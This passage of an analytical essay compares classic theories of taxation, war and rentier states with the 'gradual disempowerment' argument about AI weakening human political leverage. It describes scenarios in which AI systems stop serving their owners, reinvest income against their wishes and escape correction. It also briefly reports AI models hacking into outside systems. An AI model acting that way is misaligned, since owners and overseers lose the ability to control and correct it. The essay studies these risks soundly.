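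Black Southerners had lost their protection from outside the South. National Republican leaders had once wanted their votes, but in 1896 the party won the presidency and both houses of Congress without needing the South, so Black Southerners had less leverage over it. The Senate had already dropped a bill for federal supervision of elections in 1891, and in 1903 the Supreme Court refused to order Alabama to register Black voters, even though their right to vote was written into the Constitution.

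The later recovery of these rights fits even less well with the idea that people have a say because their work is valuable, since Black Southerners regained the vote just as landowners stopped needing their labour. By the time Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965, machines picked most of the South's cotton. Millions of Black people had moved to northern cities, where politicians wanted their votes, and the civil rights movement had made the situation in the South hard for the federal government to ignore. Mechanisation may even have helped, by making landowners less determined to control their workers.

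Some gains from Reconstruction also outlasted Black residents' ability to vote. They continued to own more farms and homes where the federal presence had been stronger, perhaps because their representatives had obtained more money for schools.

The South kept holding elections throughout. *Persistence of Power, Elites and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) uses the South to illustrate "captured democracy", in which elections survive but economic institutions favour the elite. Garfinkel's forecast and most statistics on democratic survival classify whole countries as democratic or not, so they can easily miss a loss of representation within a country. The United States remained a competitive democracy by the standards of the time, even though almost no Black citizens could vote in much of the South.

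### Surveillance and the cost of repression

*When We Are No Longer Needed*, an earlier article by Von Knebel (2025), quotes the political scientist Robert Dahl's rule of thumb that those in power tolerate their opponents when suppressing them would be more trouble than tolerating them. AI could make suppression much cheaper because watching people has always taken a great deal of labour. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees, and even more informers, for a population of 16 million. Software can now transcribe phone calls, recognise faces and read millions of messages, so a government could watch its people with far fewer staff.

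The best evidence comes from China. Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman reported in 2023 that local governments there bought more facial-recognition AI after episodes of unrest. Places that had bought more of it then had less unrest when the weather was good for protests. Using the weather helps rule out the possibility that these places had become calmer for other reasons.

A 2021 article by the political scientist Xu Xu bears even more directly on the AI argument. As digital surveillance spread across China, local governments that had it arrested more activists and provided fewer public goods. They seem to have relied less on keeping people content and more on targeted repression. These officials never faced competitive elections, so the result is a much better guide to dictatorships than to democracies.

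Governments are also trying newer systems. In March 2025, United Nations investigators reported that Iran was using drones and facial recognition to enforce its rules on women's headscarves. In October 2025, OpenAI said it had banned accounts, apparently linked to Chinese government entities, that had asked ChatGPT for help designing tools to monitor social media. These reports show what governments want to do with AI, but they don't measure whether it makes revolt less likely.

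Surveillance hasn't made rulers safe so far. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against strict Covid rules, even though the country had one of the densest camera networks in the world. The police used phone data to trace some of the protesters, but the government dropped most of the rules within weeks. In September 2025, young Nepalis who had organised partly on the chat platform Discord brought down their government in two days. East Germany's secret police knew a good deal about the protests of 1989, but the country's leaders still needed people willing to shoot at the protesters to stop them.

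In a democracy, people can remove a government without a revolt, so surveillance would probably harm opposition organisers first. In Poland, the phone of Krzysztof Brejza, who ran the main opposition party's 2019 campaign, was repeatedly hacked with spyware that the government had bought. The governing party won that election and lost power after the next one, in 2023. A spy agency needs staff to go through what it collects, which limits how many people it can follow. With AI, a government could monitor every candidate, journalist and local organiser in the country this closely.

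## Whether political voice would pass to AI owners

A government could keep its elections and still respond most to whoever supplied its money and security. According to the bargaining theories, AI owners would gain the influence of the taxpayers and soldiers that AI replaced, but these owners could be a few shareholders, the government itself or the whole population.

### Four kinds of control

| Who controls the AI | Who can withhold what | Whom the government must satisfy | Which people lose |
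|---|---|---|---|
| A few private firms | Firms can withhold investment, taxable profits and AI services | The firms' owners and key staff | Almost everyone else |
| The state | Engineers and guards can refuse to run the systems, and foreign suppliers can refuse to sell chips | Whoever can remove the leader | Former owners and anyone outside that group |
| Citizens, in roughly equal shares | Citizens can withhold income or computing power, if they really control their shares | Citizens | Foreigners without shares, and anyone who would otherwise have owned more |
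| AI systems that no human effectively directs | The systems can withhold everything, and people nothing | No human | All humans, including the owners on paper |

The table leaves out voting. In the first three cases, a government that could lose an election would also have to satisfy voters.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes how the private firms might gain their influence. He assumes that advanced AI will need expensive equipment and knowledge that few companies have. A government that fears China and badly wants economic growth exempts these companies from rules on land, energy and data, and may protect them from competitors. As AI displaces workers, the government loses income tax just when more people need benefits. To tax profits instead, it has to make a fiscal contract with very few taxpayers, the AI companies, which gives them considerable power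 over what it spends the money on.

The companies would also have a threat that ordinary taxpayers never had. Once other businesses had replaced their staff with AI, an AI company could cut off a firm or a whole country that displeased it. Carvalho compares this to a national strike. The company could also secretly supply a worse system, and the customer might struggle to prove it.

This threat would largely disappear if anyone could run very capable AI cheaply, which Carvalho thought more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a low-cost model in January 2025. Power might then go to companies that sell AI applications, or to people who already had money and connections. Workers would still lose their leverage, because cheap AI could replace them as well as expensive AI could.

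In his worst case, rich families stop trading with everyone else. A family that owns a car factory converts it to make robots, which grow its food and do its housework, so there are no sales or wages to tax. This is hard to reconcile with his own account of the chip industry, in which one Taiwanese company makes 92 per cent of the most advanced processors with equipment from a single Dutch firm. A family with a car factory couldn't make those chips, so it would have to keep trading with somebody.

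A state that owned the AI would be more like the Gulf monarchies. A dictator who owned it would need support only from the people able to remove him. An elected government would still need votes, but its members would control the country's main source of income and have more to lose by leaving office. The United States has taken small steps towards public ownership. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 deals for shares, or for rights to acquire them, in Donald Trump's second term. They cost around $30 billion, and most were in chips, minerals and quantum computing, not in the companies that develop leading AI models.

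If citizens owned the AI, the government would have to tax them to raise money, and the fiscal contract could continue with AI income in place of wages. But even if ownership started out equal, it might not stay equal. From 1992, Russia gave its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers cheaply during high inflation, and managers and investors gained control of the companies.

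People can also own a large part of a company without controlling it. In Carvalho's example, an investor holds 51 per cent of a company, which holds 51 per cent of ten others, each of which holds 51 per cent of ten more. The investor controls companies worth $300 billion but is entitled to only 30 per cent of their profits. Citizens could own all the other shares, receive most of the income and still be unable to withhold anything from the government.

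### Leaders who need few supporters

*The Dictator's Handbook* (2011), by the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith, popularises selectorate theory, which they developed with two colleagues. The theory starts from a leader's need to stay in office. The selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the members whose support the leader needs. That coalition may be a few dozen generals in a dictatorship and many millions of voters in a democracy.

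Suppose a leader has 1,000 to spend. He can divide it among the supporters he needs to stay in power, or build a water system worth 2 to every person in the country. If he needs 100 supporters, each would get 10 in cash and prefer that to the water. If he needs 1,000, each would get only 1 and prefer the water. He builds the water system only if he needs more than 500 supporters, regardless of how many people live in the country.

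AI could let a dictator rule with fewer officers and officials, and the theory predicts that he would then spend less on things that benefit everyone. In a democracy, the size of the coalition a leader needs depends on the electoral rules, and AI wouldn't reduce the number of votes needed to win.

In this theory, supporters can demand less when the leader can easily replace them. A leader with twenty similar AI suppliers could drop one that asked for too much, but a leader with a single supplier would have to meet its demands. Competition between AI companies would therefore help the leader, but it would help the public only if he had to share the benefit. Carvalho wants competition authorities to limit economic power as well as protect consumers. He expects AI companies to resist, and thinks citizens may have to rely on rivalry within the elite to get such a policy.

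The evidence for selectorate theory is weaker than its logic. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone reanalysed its statistical tests in 2008 and found that many of the main results disappeared once they controlled properly for democracy. Coalition size may be little more than another measure of how democratic a country is.

### Which AI assets can move

In Bates and Lien's model, owners' bargaining power depends partly on whether they can take their assets elsewhere. Some kinds of assets that an AI company owns are much easier to move than others.

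| Asset | How easily it can move |
|---|---|
| Data centre buildings and power connections | Not at all once built |
| Chips | By ship or plane, if export rules allow it and the new site has enough electricity |
| Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Over a network or on a drive, but they need chips to run |
| Staff | Quickly to a rival nearby, more slowly to another country |
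| Profits | On paper, without anything else moving |
| The company's legal home | With difficulty, since the home government can tax or block the move |

Profits are probably the easiest to move. An AI company could place its intellectual property in a tax haven and charge its subsidiaries elsewhere for using it, so that those subsidiaries reported little profit. The economists Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated that in 2015 multinational companies moved 36 per cent of the profits they earned outside their home countries to tax havens.

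Model weights are almost as mobile, but this also makes them easy to steal. Carvalho expects companies to need the government's protection against foreign spies, which would give the government something to bargain with. A government that seized the weights would have the whole model but would still need chips and skilled people to use and improve it.

A data centre exposes its owner to the obsolescing bargain, but seizing one may not pay for long. Suppose a government could collect 30 a year in tax from a data centre, or seize it and earn 100 in the first year. If its earnings then halved every year for lack of new chips and better models, they would never total 200, and the tax would have brought in more by the end of the seventh year. A ruler who doubted he would stay in power that long might seize it anyway.

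Companies can also build their next data centre elsewhere, so a country that treats one owner badly may lose later investment. This threat is much stronger against a small country than against the United States, where the leading American companies have their headquarters, most of their staff and many of their data centres.

### What firms and governments can refuse each other

A government can refuse a company building permits, power connections or export licences. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect a country's economic power to depend increasingly on how many advanced chips it has. They compare chips with uranium, which governments learned to track and restrict, and suggest security features that would report where each chip is. A government able to track and restrict chips in this way could stop a company from using them in a country the government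 disapproved of.

Governments also have courts and police. Owning a payments company that hundreds of millions of people used didn't protect Jack Ma, the founder of China's Ant Group, after he criticised financial regulators in October 2020. The next month the regulators stopped the company's share sale, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to start. Ma gave up control of Ant in 2023.

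Severini thinks the US government couldn't make good use of its power to nationalise AI firms, because their value lies in how quickly they innovate. He asks how many of Anthropic's staff would stay after a government takeover instead of joining another company. This is a good objection as long as the staff are hard to replace and have another company to join. If AI came to do most AI research, the government could seize a company and lose much less. Automation could therefore eventually weaken AI owners as well as workers.

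For now, companies have leverage over armed forces. Severini points out that Elon Musk denied Ukraine the use of Starlink, his satellite internet service, in waters near Crimea. During the Iran war, Musk's company SpaceX and the Pentagon argued over which subscription the military needed to control its drones, and each drone ended up costing twice as much. The government sanctioned Anthropic after the company disagreed with the Department of War over autonomous weapons, and a legal dispute followed, but the military didn't immediately stop using Anthropic's Claude model and used it in strikes on Iran.

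AI companies also depend on outside investors. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that OpenAI first sought at least $30 billion, then lowered its target to $15–20 billion as concern grew about the cost of AI infrastructure. Investors from the United Arab Emirates joined the round, and the Saudi company Humain had put $3 billion into Musk's xAI earlier in the year. Companies that still need this much investment can't yet fund a government the way an oil field can. Foreign rulers may also be among those who gain influence through these companies.

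Other dealings in 2026 are hard to read as a victory for either side. On 29 September, Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to control and monitor their models, have an internal team and an outside evaluator check this work, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, notes that the accord doesn't provide for a common government-appointed auditor, and that the companies will meet to develop the standards themselves.

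These terms are lenient, given that they follow what Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet. Such terms would be expected if the government needed the companies more than the companies needed it. But Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as part of his legacy, so he may have wanted lenient rules anyway. The accord also refers vaguely to future laws, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called the accord only "a start".

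In other cases the government seems to have had more power than the companies. Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'* (2026) describes a rule from January that lets companies sell certain AI chips to China only if the US government gets a share of the proceeds. The article also reports that Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive less than two weeks after removing him, allegedly under intense lobbying from the White House. If that is right, the president helped decide who ran one of the world's most valuable companies without owning any of it. Kalash's *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (2026) argues that nationalisation rarely begins with a seizure, and that governments are already gaining control through subsidies, purchases, export rules and small shareholdings.

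AI companies have backed some state laws as well. Anthropic supported California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, which makes large developers publish their plans for managing the most serious risks and report safety incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI expressed support for New York's RAISE Act, a similar law. Their support may mean that the laws require little of them. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a stricter bill that much of the industry opposed.

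However, AI owners disagree about regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a political group that promised to spend against Alex Bores, a sponsor of the New York law who was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour regulating AI. A politician who offends one set of owners can look to another for help, so each set has less leverage than they would all have together.

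### Shares and computing power for citizens

Several proposals would give the public part of the income from AI. OpenAI called for a Public Wealth Fund in April 2026. According to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*, the company has discussed giving the federal government 5 per cent of its shares, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wants other American AI developers to contribute as much. At the valuation used in the talks, OpenAI's 5 per cent would be worth nearly $43 billion, or about $125 for each American. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wants the largest AI companies to hand over half their shares.

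OpenAI might gain considerable influence in return for its 5 per cent. The Decoder suggests that close ties to the government would help shield it from regulation, and Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, similarly thinks AI companies may be seeking insurance. A company that gives up a small share of its profits to avoid a costly law is making the kind of bargain Bates and Lien describe.

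Such a fund would give citizens income but nothing they could withhold from the government. The government would hold the shares and pay the dividends, so citizens would depend on it. Sanders's plan includes voting rights and seats on company boards, but the government would hold these too. Citizens could influence how officials used them only through elections, as with other policies now.

Giving people computing power might do more. In 2024 Altman suggested that everyone could get a share of an advanced model's computing capacity, to use, sell or give away. If people could refuse to sell their shares, anyone who needed that capacity would have to offer them something.

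But a large share of citizens would have to refuse together. Suppose citizens own 30 per cent of a country's computing power and the government can manage with 80 per cent of the total. If a third of citizens switch off their shares, 90 per cent is still running and the government can ignore them. More than two-thirds would have to take part before the government ran short. They would need something like a trade union to organise them, and the government could offer some of them money to stay out of it.

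The refusal would also be useless if the government could cancel the shares. A person's computing power would probably be in a distant data centre, where the operator could reassign it in seconds. Legal ownership doesn't always stop a government from taking property. In 2008 Argentina was a democracy and workers owned their private pension accounts, but its Congress voted to move the accounts, worth more than $20 billion, into the state system in return for a promise of state pensions.

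A stake that the government can cancel may still help people if the government has some other reason not to cancel it. In 2017 Alaska's Supreme Court ruled that the governor could cut the yearly oil dividend, so residents have no guaranteed right to a particular amount, but voters have punished politicians for cutting it. A dividend from AI might similarly strengthen people who already had a vote, but it would do little to protect people who had lost theirs. People in countries without AI companies would also need some claim on foreign firms, which a national fund doesn't give them.

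### When no human directs the assets

In the first three cases, some people gain what others lose. Even in the worst future Carvalho imagines, where most of humanity is gone, a small human elite still gives the orders. So if AI replaced everyone's labour, humans as a whole wouldn't necessarily lose influence over the state. The AI's owners and the state's rulers would have to lose it too.

Private owners would lose control of their assets to the AI systems themselves only if three things happened. First, owners would have to leave the important decisions to AI systems, perhaps because competitors that did so grew faster. This alone wouldn't be enough, since many shareholders already take no part in running their companies and still receive the profits. Second, the systems would have to stop serving their owners, for example by reinvesting all the income in more computing power against the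 owners' wishes. Third, nobody would have to be able or willing to take the assets back. Shareholders can replace a company's managers, a court can order its sale, and a government can cut off a data centre's electricity. All of these measures would have to fail, or the people responsible would have to rely so heavily on AI advice that they never tried them.

These changes depend on how AI systems behave and how much control people give them. None of them follows from the theories about taxes and war, in which the people who hold the resources know what they want and act on it. OpenAI's models hacked into outside systems in 2026, which is some evidence of AI systems acting outside their owners' control. But OpenAI could still pause or retrain the models, and the models didn't own anything that a government needed.

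## What gradual disempowerment adds to the older theories

Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems could escape their owners' control, a risk that theories of taxes and war barely address. But most of their argument about the state comes from those theories, so a political scientist could fairly ask whether "gradual disempowerment" is a new name for something the field has studied for decades.

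### The charge of repackaging

In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit sums up the argument as the claim that civilisation serves people mostly because they are useful to economies, to states and to the evolution of culture. Luciani made much the same argument about oil states in 1987. Tilly described governments that got their weapons from a superpower and didn't have to bargain with their own people. In 1954 Andreski was already considering both the need for soldiers and the ease of repression. Garfinkel used theories of democracy to forecast the effects of automation four years before the gradual disempowerment paper appeared. Von Knebel drew similar worries in 2026 from research written largely without AI in mind.

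The competition between states that drives gradual disempowerment is already part of Tilly's theory. In Tilly's Europe, states that neglected war tended to disappear, so rulers had to raise money and men from their populations, which involved more people in the state. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to reduce people's involvement instead, by pushing states to replace them with AI to avoid falling behind their rivals.

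"Gradual Disempowerment" openly credits Tilly, Levi and rentier state theory in its section on the state, and it also discusses earlier work on competition between states. The charge is therefore a fair description of that section.

### Schools built to teach obedience

The paper uses some of its other sources less carefully. It links the state's dependence on people to schooling and political participation, but the two studies it cites don't support that link well.

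Paglayan (2022), in *Education or Indoctrination?*, argues that many undemocratic governments paid for primary schools to make children obedient, and that violent uprisings persuaded hesitant elites to fund them. In Europe and Latin America, most children were already in primary school before democracy emerged. Frederick II of Prussia wanted rural children to learn enough that they wouldn't steal or murder, but he worried that those who learned too much would rush off to the cities to become clerks.

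Paglayan compared school enrolment in 40 countries between 1828 and 2015. Twelve of them had a civil war under an undemocratic government. Enrolment in these countries averaged 20 per cent just before the war, and she estimates that the war raised it by 11.2 percentage points within twenty years. She found no such effect from banking crises.

She then looked at Chile, where rebels in the mining province of Atacama fought the government in 1859. They wanted lower taxes on copper and silver exports, a weaker president and no Church involvement in the state. After defeating them, the government took charge of primary schooling and expanded it most in Atacama. Paglayan estimates that the province would otherwise have had 26 per cent fewer primary schools. The schools were unlikely to be a concession to the rebels, because they were Catholic and their textbooks told children that subjects must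 obey and behave well. Neighbouring Coquimbo also had mines and rebels, but the government beat its rebels easily and barely expanded schooling there.

She acknowledges that other changes may have coincided with the civil wars, so the comparison between countries can't prove that war caused the expansion. A 2025 Education Next review of her later book, *Raised to Obey*, also suggests that the United States may be an exception, since its public schools developed within a democracy.

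The other study is less relevant because its findings don't concern schools or votes. *Violent conflicts and state capacity* (Babajide, Ahmad and Coleman, 2021) examined 49 African countries from 2000 to 2015 and found that conflict reduced tax revenue but raised military spending.

Kulveit and colleagues don't need either study for their main claim, because Tilly and Levi support it better. But Paglayan's work should change what they predict. Chile's government depended on people in Atacama not to rebel, and it responded by trying to change them instead of giving them what they wanted. If AI made revolt hopeless, a government like this would lose one reason to pay for schools, as the pessimists expect, but the schools were never a concession to the people who would lose them. Or it might keep the schools and use AI tutors to teach obedience more cheaply.

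### Losing several kinds of leverage together

The paper's case is stronger when it considers a state that stops needing taxpayers, soldiers and workers at about the same time. Suppose a concession costs the government 20 a year. Taxpayers could make it lose 50 by refusing to pay, and soldiers could make it lose the same by refusing to fight. If machines replace the soldiers, the taxpayers' threat is still enough to preserve the concession, so the change looks harmless. If AI profits then replace the taxes, the government can withdraw the concession without facing either threat. Evidence from countries where citizens lost one kind of leverage may therefore be a poor guide to what happens when they lose them all.

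Parts of this argument are older. In Levi's theory, rulers depend on other people for wealth, weapons and political support, and Garfinkel had already argued that automation would make strikes pointless and protests easy to break up. But the historical theorists had no reason to ask what would happen if rulers stopped needing other people for wealth, weapons and support all at once, because no large state had been in that position.

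Qatar and the United Arab Emirates come fairly close to not depending on their citizens. Their citizens pay little tax and foreigners do most of the work, although both governments conscript young men. These citizens have little political say, as the argument predicts, but it doesn't predict how well they live.

AI might also replace some kinds of work many years before others. If it took over accounting long before nursing, building or soldiering, the state would still need nurses, builders and soldiers. They could bargain for protections while elections still mattered, though they might do so only for themselves.

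The idea of simultaneous loss also makes the theory harder to refute. Whenever a state stays responsive after automating something, a defender can point to something else it still needs people for. To rule out that reply, defenders would have to say in advance which needs matter and how much.

### Replacing the people who carry out orders

The idea that rulers depend on the people who carry out their orders is very old. In 1741 the philosopher David Hume pointed out that a tyrant might drive his subjects like animals, but he still had to win over his own guards. Hume assumed that those guards would be human. Foreign mercenaries and salaried officials could replace a ruler's own subjects, but they were also people with opinions of their own. AI could be the first replacement that doesn't involve anyone who might refuse. This is probably the paper's best addition to the theory of the state,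 because the older theories all assume that rulers need people to carry out their orders.

Levi's theory treats tax collectors mainly as a burden on the ruler, who has to supervise them. Kulveit and colleagues treat officials' judgement as a protection for the public. Either can be true. In the American South after Reconstruction, voter registrars used their discretion over literacy tests to turn Black applicants away. Software that applied one standard to everybody would have been fairer, unless someone had designed it to discriminate. The danger is greatest when the software obeys whoever is in charge, even when that breaks the law.

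*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), by Subramanyam Sahoo, describes how officials could lose their role without anyone planning it. Automated systems direct resources to whatever attracts the most attention. Human deliberation then looks slow and expensive by comparison, so institutions cut it to save money. This is believable for a ministry under pressure to reduce its budget, but the paper's scenario, set around 2049, can only illustrate the mechanism.

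### Economy, culture and state

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that losses of human influence over the economy, culture and the state would reinforce one another. People can now use influence in one area to protect it in another. Voters make governments regulate companies, and wages help to pay for unions and parties. If AI weakened people's influence in all three areas, any remedy in one would depend on another where they were also losing influence. For example, a plan to tax AI profits and pay everyone an income assumes that the government would still be willing to do this.

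The argument linking wealth to politics is old. Marx and Engels wrote in the 1840s that the class that controls material production also controls the production of ideas, and Acemoglu and Robinson's account of captured democracies is a more recent version. The paper's point about culture is more original. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* praises the observation that cultures have so far had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive. A religion that persuaded all its followers to stop farming would have died out when they starved, but it could keep spreading if machines grew the food.

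Theories of taxes and war have no equivalent of the idea that AI-made media could change what people want. If it did, a government could follow public opinion closely and still leave people worse off, so a measure of responsiveness based on opinion could be misleading.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. He thinks people would notice what was happening, organise and push back. Customers who expect their bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and people who expect AI to ruin them may likewise cause an upheaval before it does. He calls such a break in society a social singularity. He also argues that Kulveit and colleagues use social science superficially, because they describe society as a set of interacting systems and leave out most of the conflict.

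This criticism applies well to their use of Tilly, because in his account subjects won concessions by resisting. But Jedlička shows only that resistance is likely, not that it would succeed, and he presents his historical examples as mainly illustrative. People start with votes and wages, and each could help protect the other, so the links between economy, culture and state could also slow the decline. Nobody has measured how strong the feedback would be in either direction.

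### Ministers and shareholders who lose control

In the older theories, a ruler usually gains when his people lose leverage. Kulveit and colleagues think that rulers and owners could lose control too. Rulers have lost control before. Egypt's sultans bought slave soldiers, called mamluks, to get an army loyal only to them, and in 1250 the mamluks took over the country. The sociologist Max Weber argued that even an absolute monarch is helpless against officials who know more than he does. The British king still has to approve every law, and people pay their taxes to His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but he decides neither. In each case, however, control passed to other people who wanted it, and the English Crown gave up much of its power only after a civil war and an invasion.

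*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) describes a more ordinary way for a government to lose control. It draws on principal-agent theory, which studies how someone who delegates a task can keep control over whoever does it. A government that automates an office may lose the staff who understood the work, and then it can't judge what the system is doing or easily take the task back.

Levi's discount rate helps explain why a ruler might accept this. A leader who could lose a war next year may hand decisions to a system he won't be able to do without in ten years.

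Several readers of the online announcement of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues doubted that humans as a whole would lose out. One expected AI-run companies to keep paying their profits to shareholders, so that power would pass to a smaller group of people. This reader asked for a simple story, plausible at each step, in which AI systems ended up with the power instead. The reader also asked what would stop a politician from winning an election by promising to feed people before building more AI.

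One of the paper's authors replied that serious disempowerment could happen even if the reader's assumptions about the world never completely failed, and that the assumption about AI rights would probably start to fail first. If the law let AI systems own property, for instance, they could build up wealth that no shareholder had a claim to. The author also admitted the paper hadn't worked out how gradual disempowerment relates to a sudden AI takeover.

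Another reader was sceptical that any of this could happen if each AI system reliably did what its designers intended. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, argues in an interview with Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, that humans could lose control over the future even then. He puts the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70–80 per cent. This is a personal judgement, since no theory of the state could produce such a figure.

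The claim that rulers and owners will lose control is the most original part of the argument and has the least evidence behind it. It would become less plausible if ministers and shareholders kept overruling and replacing their AI systems even when doing so was expensive.

### Whether the loss would be permanent

Kulveit and colleagues think people might never recover their influence after AI. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, by contrast, countries move in and out of democracy. Kings who had stopped calling their parliaments also sometimes had to call them again when they ran out of money. Political scientists have long used the term "path dependence" for changes that become hard to reverse. "Artificial Intelligence in Government" applies the term to offices that have lost their expert staff, but a government can train new staff, even if it takes ten years.

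The loss would be permanent only if AI income were reliable, revolt were hopeless, and no later ruler had a reason to seek people's help. Sahoo argues that disempowerment becomes irreversible once people can't contest decisions, but Jedlička thinks the path could branch or reverse. Even fifty years without a recovery would not prove that the loss is permanent, though one clear recovery would be evidence against it.

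### Actors, bargains and thresholds

In Tilly's account, kings, landlords and merchants want different things. Kulveit and colleagues write mostly about states and institutions in general, so it is hard to tell who would decide to replace tax inspectors with AI, who would object, and what the objectors could get in return. Tilly also explains why Prussia and Holland developed differently, and researchers who study oil try to explain why Norway and Equatorial Guinea did. Kulveit and colleagues say much less about why AI might disempower people sooner in one country than in another.

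Defenders can reply that competition can cause disempowerment without any malicious actor. Economists can explain falling prices without naming a particular shop, but they do say what each shop wants and what it would lose by charging more. Defenders can describe governments' incentives in the same way. Suppose two rival governments each choose between human officials and AI. With invented scores that combine a government's strength and its control over its own decisions, each gets 10 if both keep their officials and 7 if both replace them. If only one replaces them, it gets 12 and the other gets 5. Each government does better by replacing its officials whatever the other does, so both end up with 7 instead of 10. This version of the argument predicts that governments with dangerous rivals will automate first, and that an enforceable agreement between them could stop the process.

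"Gradual Disempowerment" suggests some things to measure, such as AI's share of the economy and the complexity of legislation, but it leaves open how much influence people could lose before the decline became hard to stop. The older theories are only partly better. Ticchi and Vindigni never measured the military threat their results depend on, but they do specify what a government would compare before granting the vote.

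*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* raises a further difficulty. The paper's framework assumes that institutions now serve people well enough for society to notice damage and correct it. If they don't, later measurements would use the wrong baseline, and proposals that rely on society to correct itself might fail.

### Observations that would separate the theories

The table compares the paper's predictions with those of the theories about taxes and soldiers.

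| Observation | Taxes and soldiers | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces officials, but the tax base and army stay the same | Little lasting change in responsiveness | Responsiveness falls |
| AI profits replace taxes on wages, but officials stay | Responsiveness falls | Responsiveness falls |
| Owners and ministers want one thing, and their AI-run organisations do another | No prediction | Becomes more common |
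| The government needs its people again | Bargaining resumes | People recover little influence |

Researchers can tell the theories apart by studying what happens when AI replaces officials, but not by studying Ireland's growing reliance on company taxes, or a larger version of it, because both theories predict the same result in that case. A government could introduce AI in some regional benefit offices before others, choosing the regions at random. Researchers would then compare how often the offices corrected mistakes after complaints, how closely they followed instructions from elected councils, and whether anybody reported unlawful orders. If the automated offices became less responsive and stayed that way after engineers had fixed the software's early faults, the loss of tax leverage couldn't be the reason, because residents would be paying as much tax as before. If nothing changed,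 officials' judgement would seem to matter less than Kulveit and colleagues think. A trial in a few offices still wouldn't show effects that appear only when the whole government is automated.

From 2016 the Australian government used an automated system, later known as Robodebt, to claim money back from people on benefits, with little checking by staff. The system assumed people had earned their income evenly over the year, which was often wrong. It unlawfully claimed about A$1.73 billion from some 433,000 people. Complaints achieved little for years. The government gave up the main method in late 2019, when a court case was going against it, and later repaid the money it had collected.

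The early years fit the paper's prediction because the government became less responsive to these people while its tax base stayed much the same. The correction fits the older theories better, although courts and journalists did more than taxpayers to bring it about. The system performed a simple calculation, and people still ran the rest of the government.

The prediction that people would lose their influence permanently would be the hardest to test, but an export ban on chips or a collapse in AI profits might allow a test. If a government then had to rehire officials and ask ordinary people for taxes, and people regained their influence within a few years, the older theories would have predicted the outcome better than gradual disempowerment.
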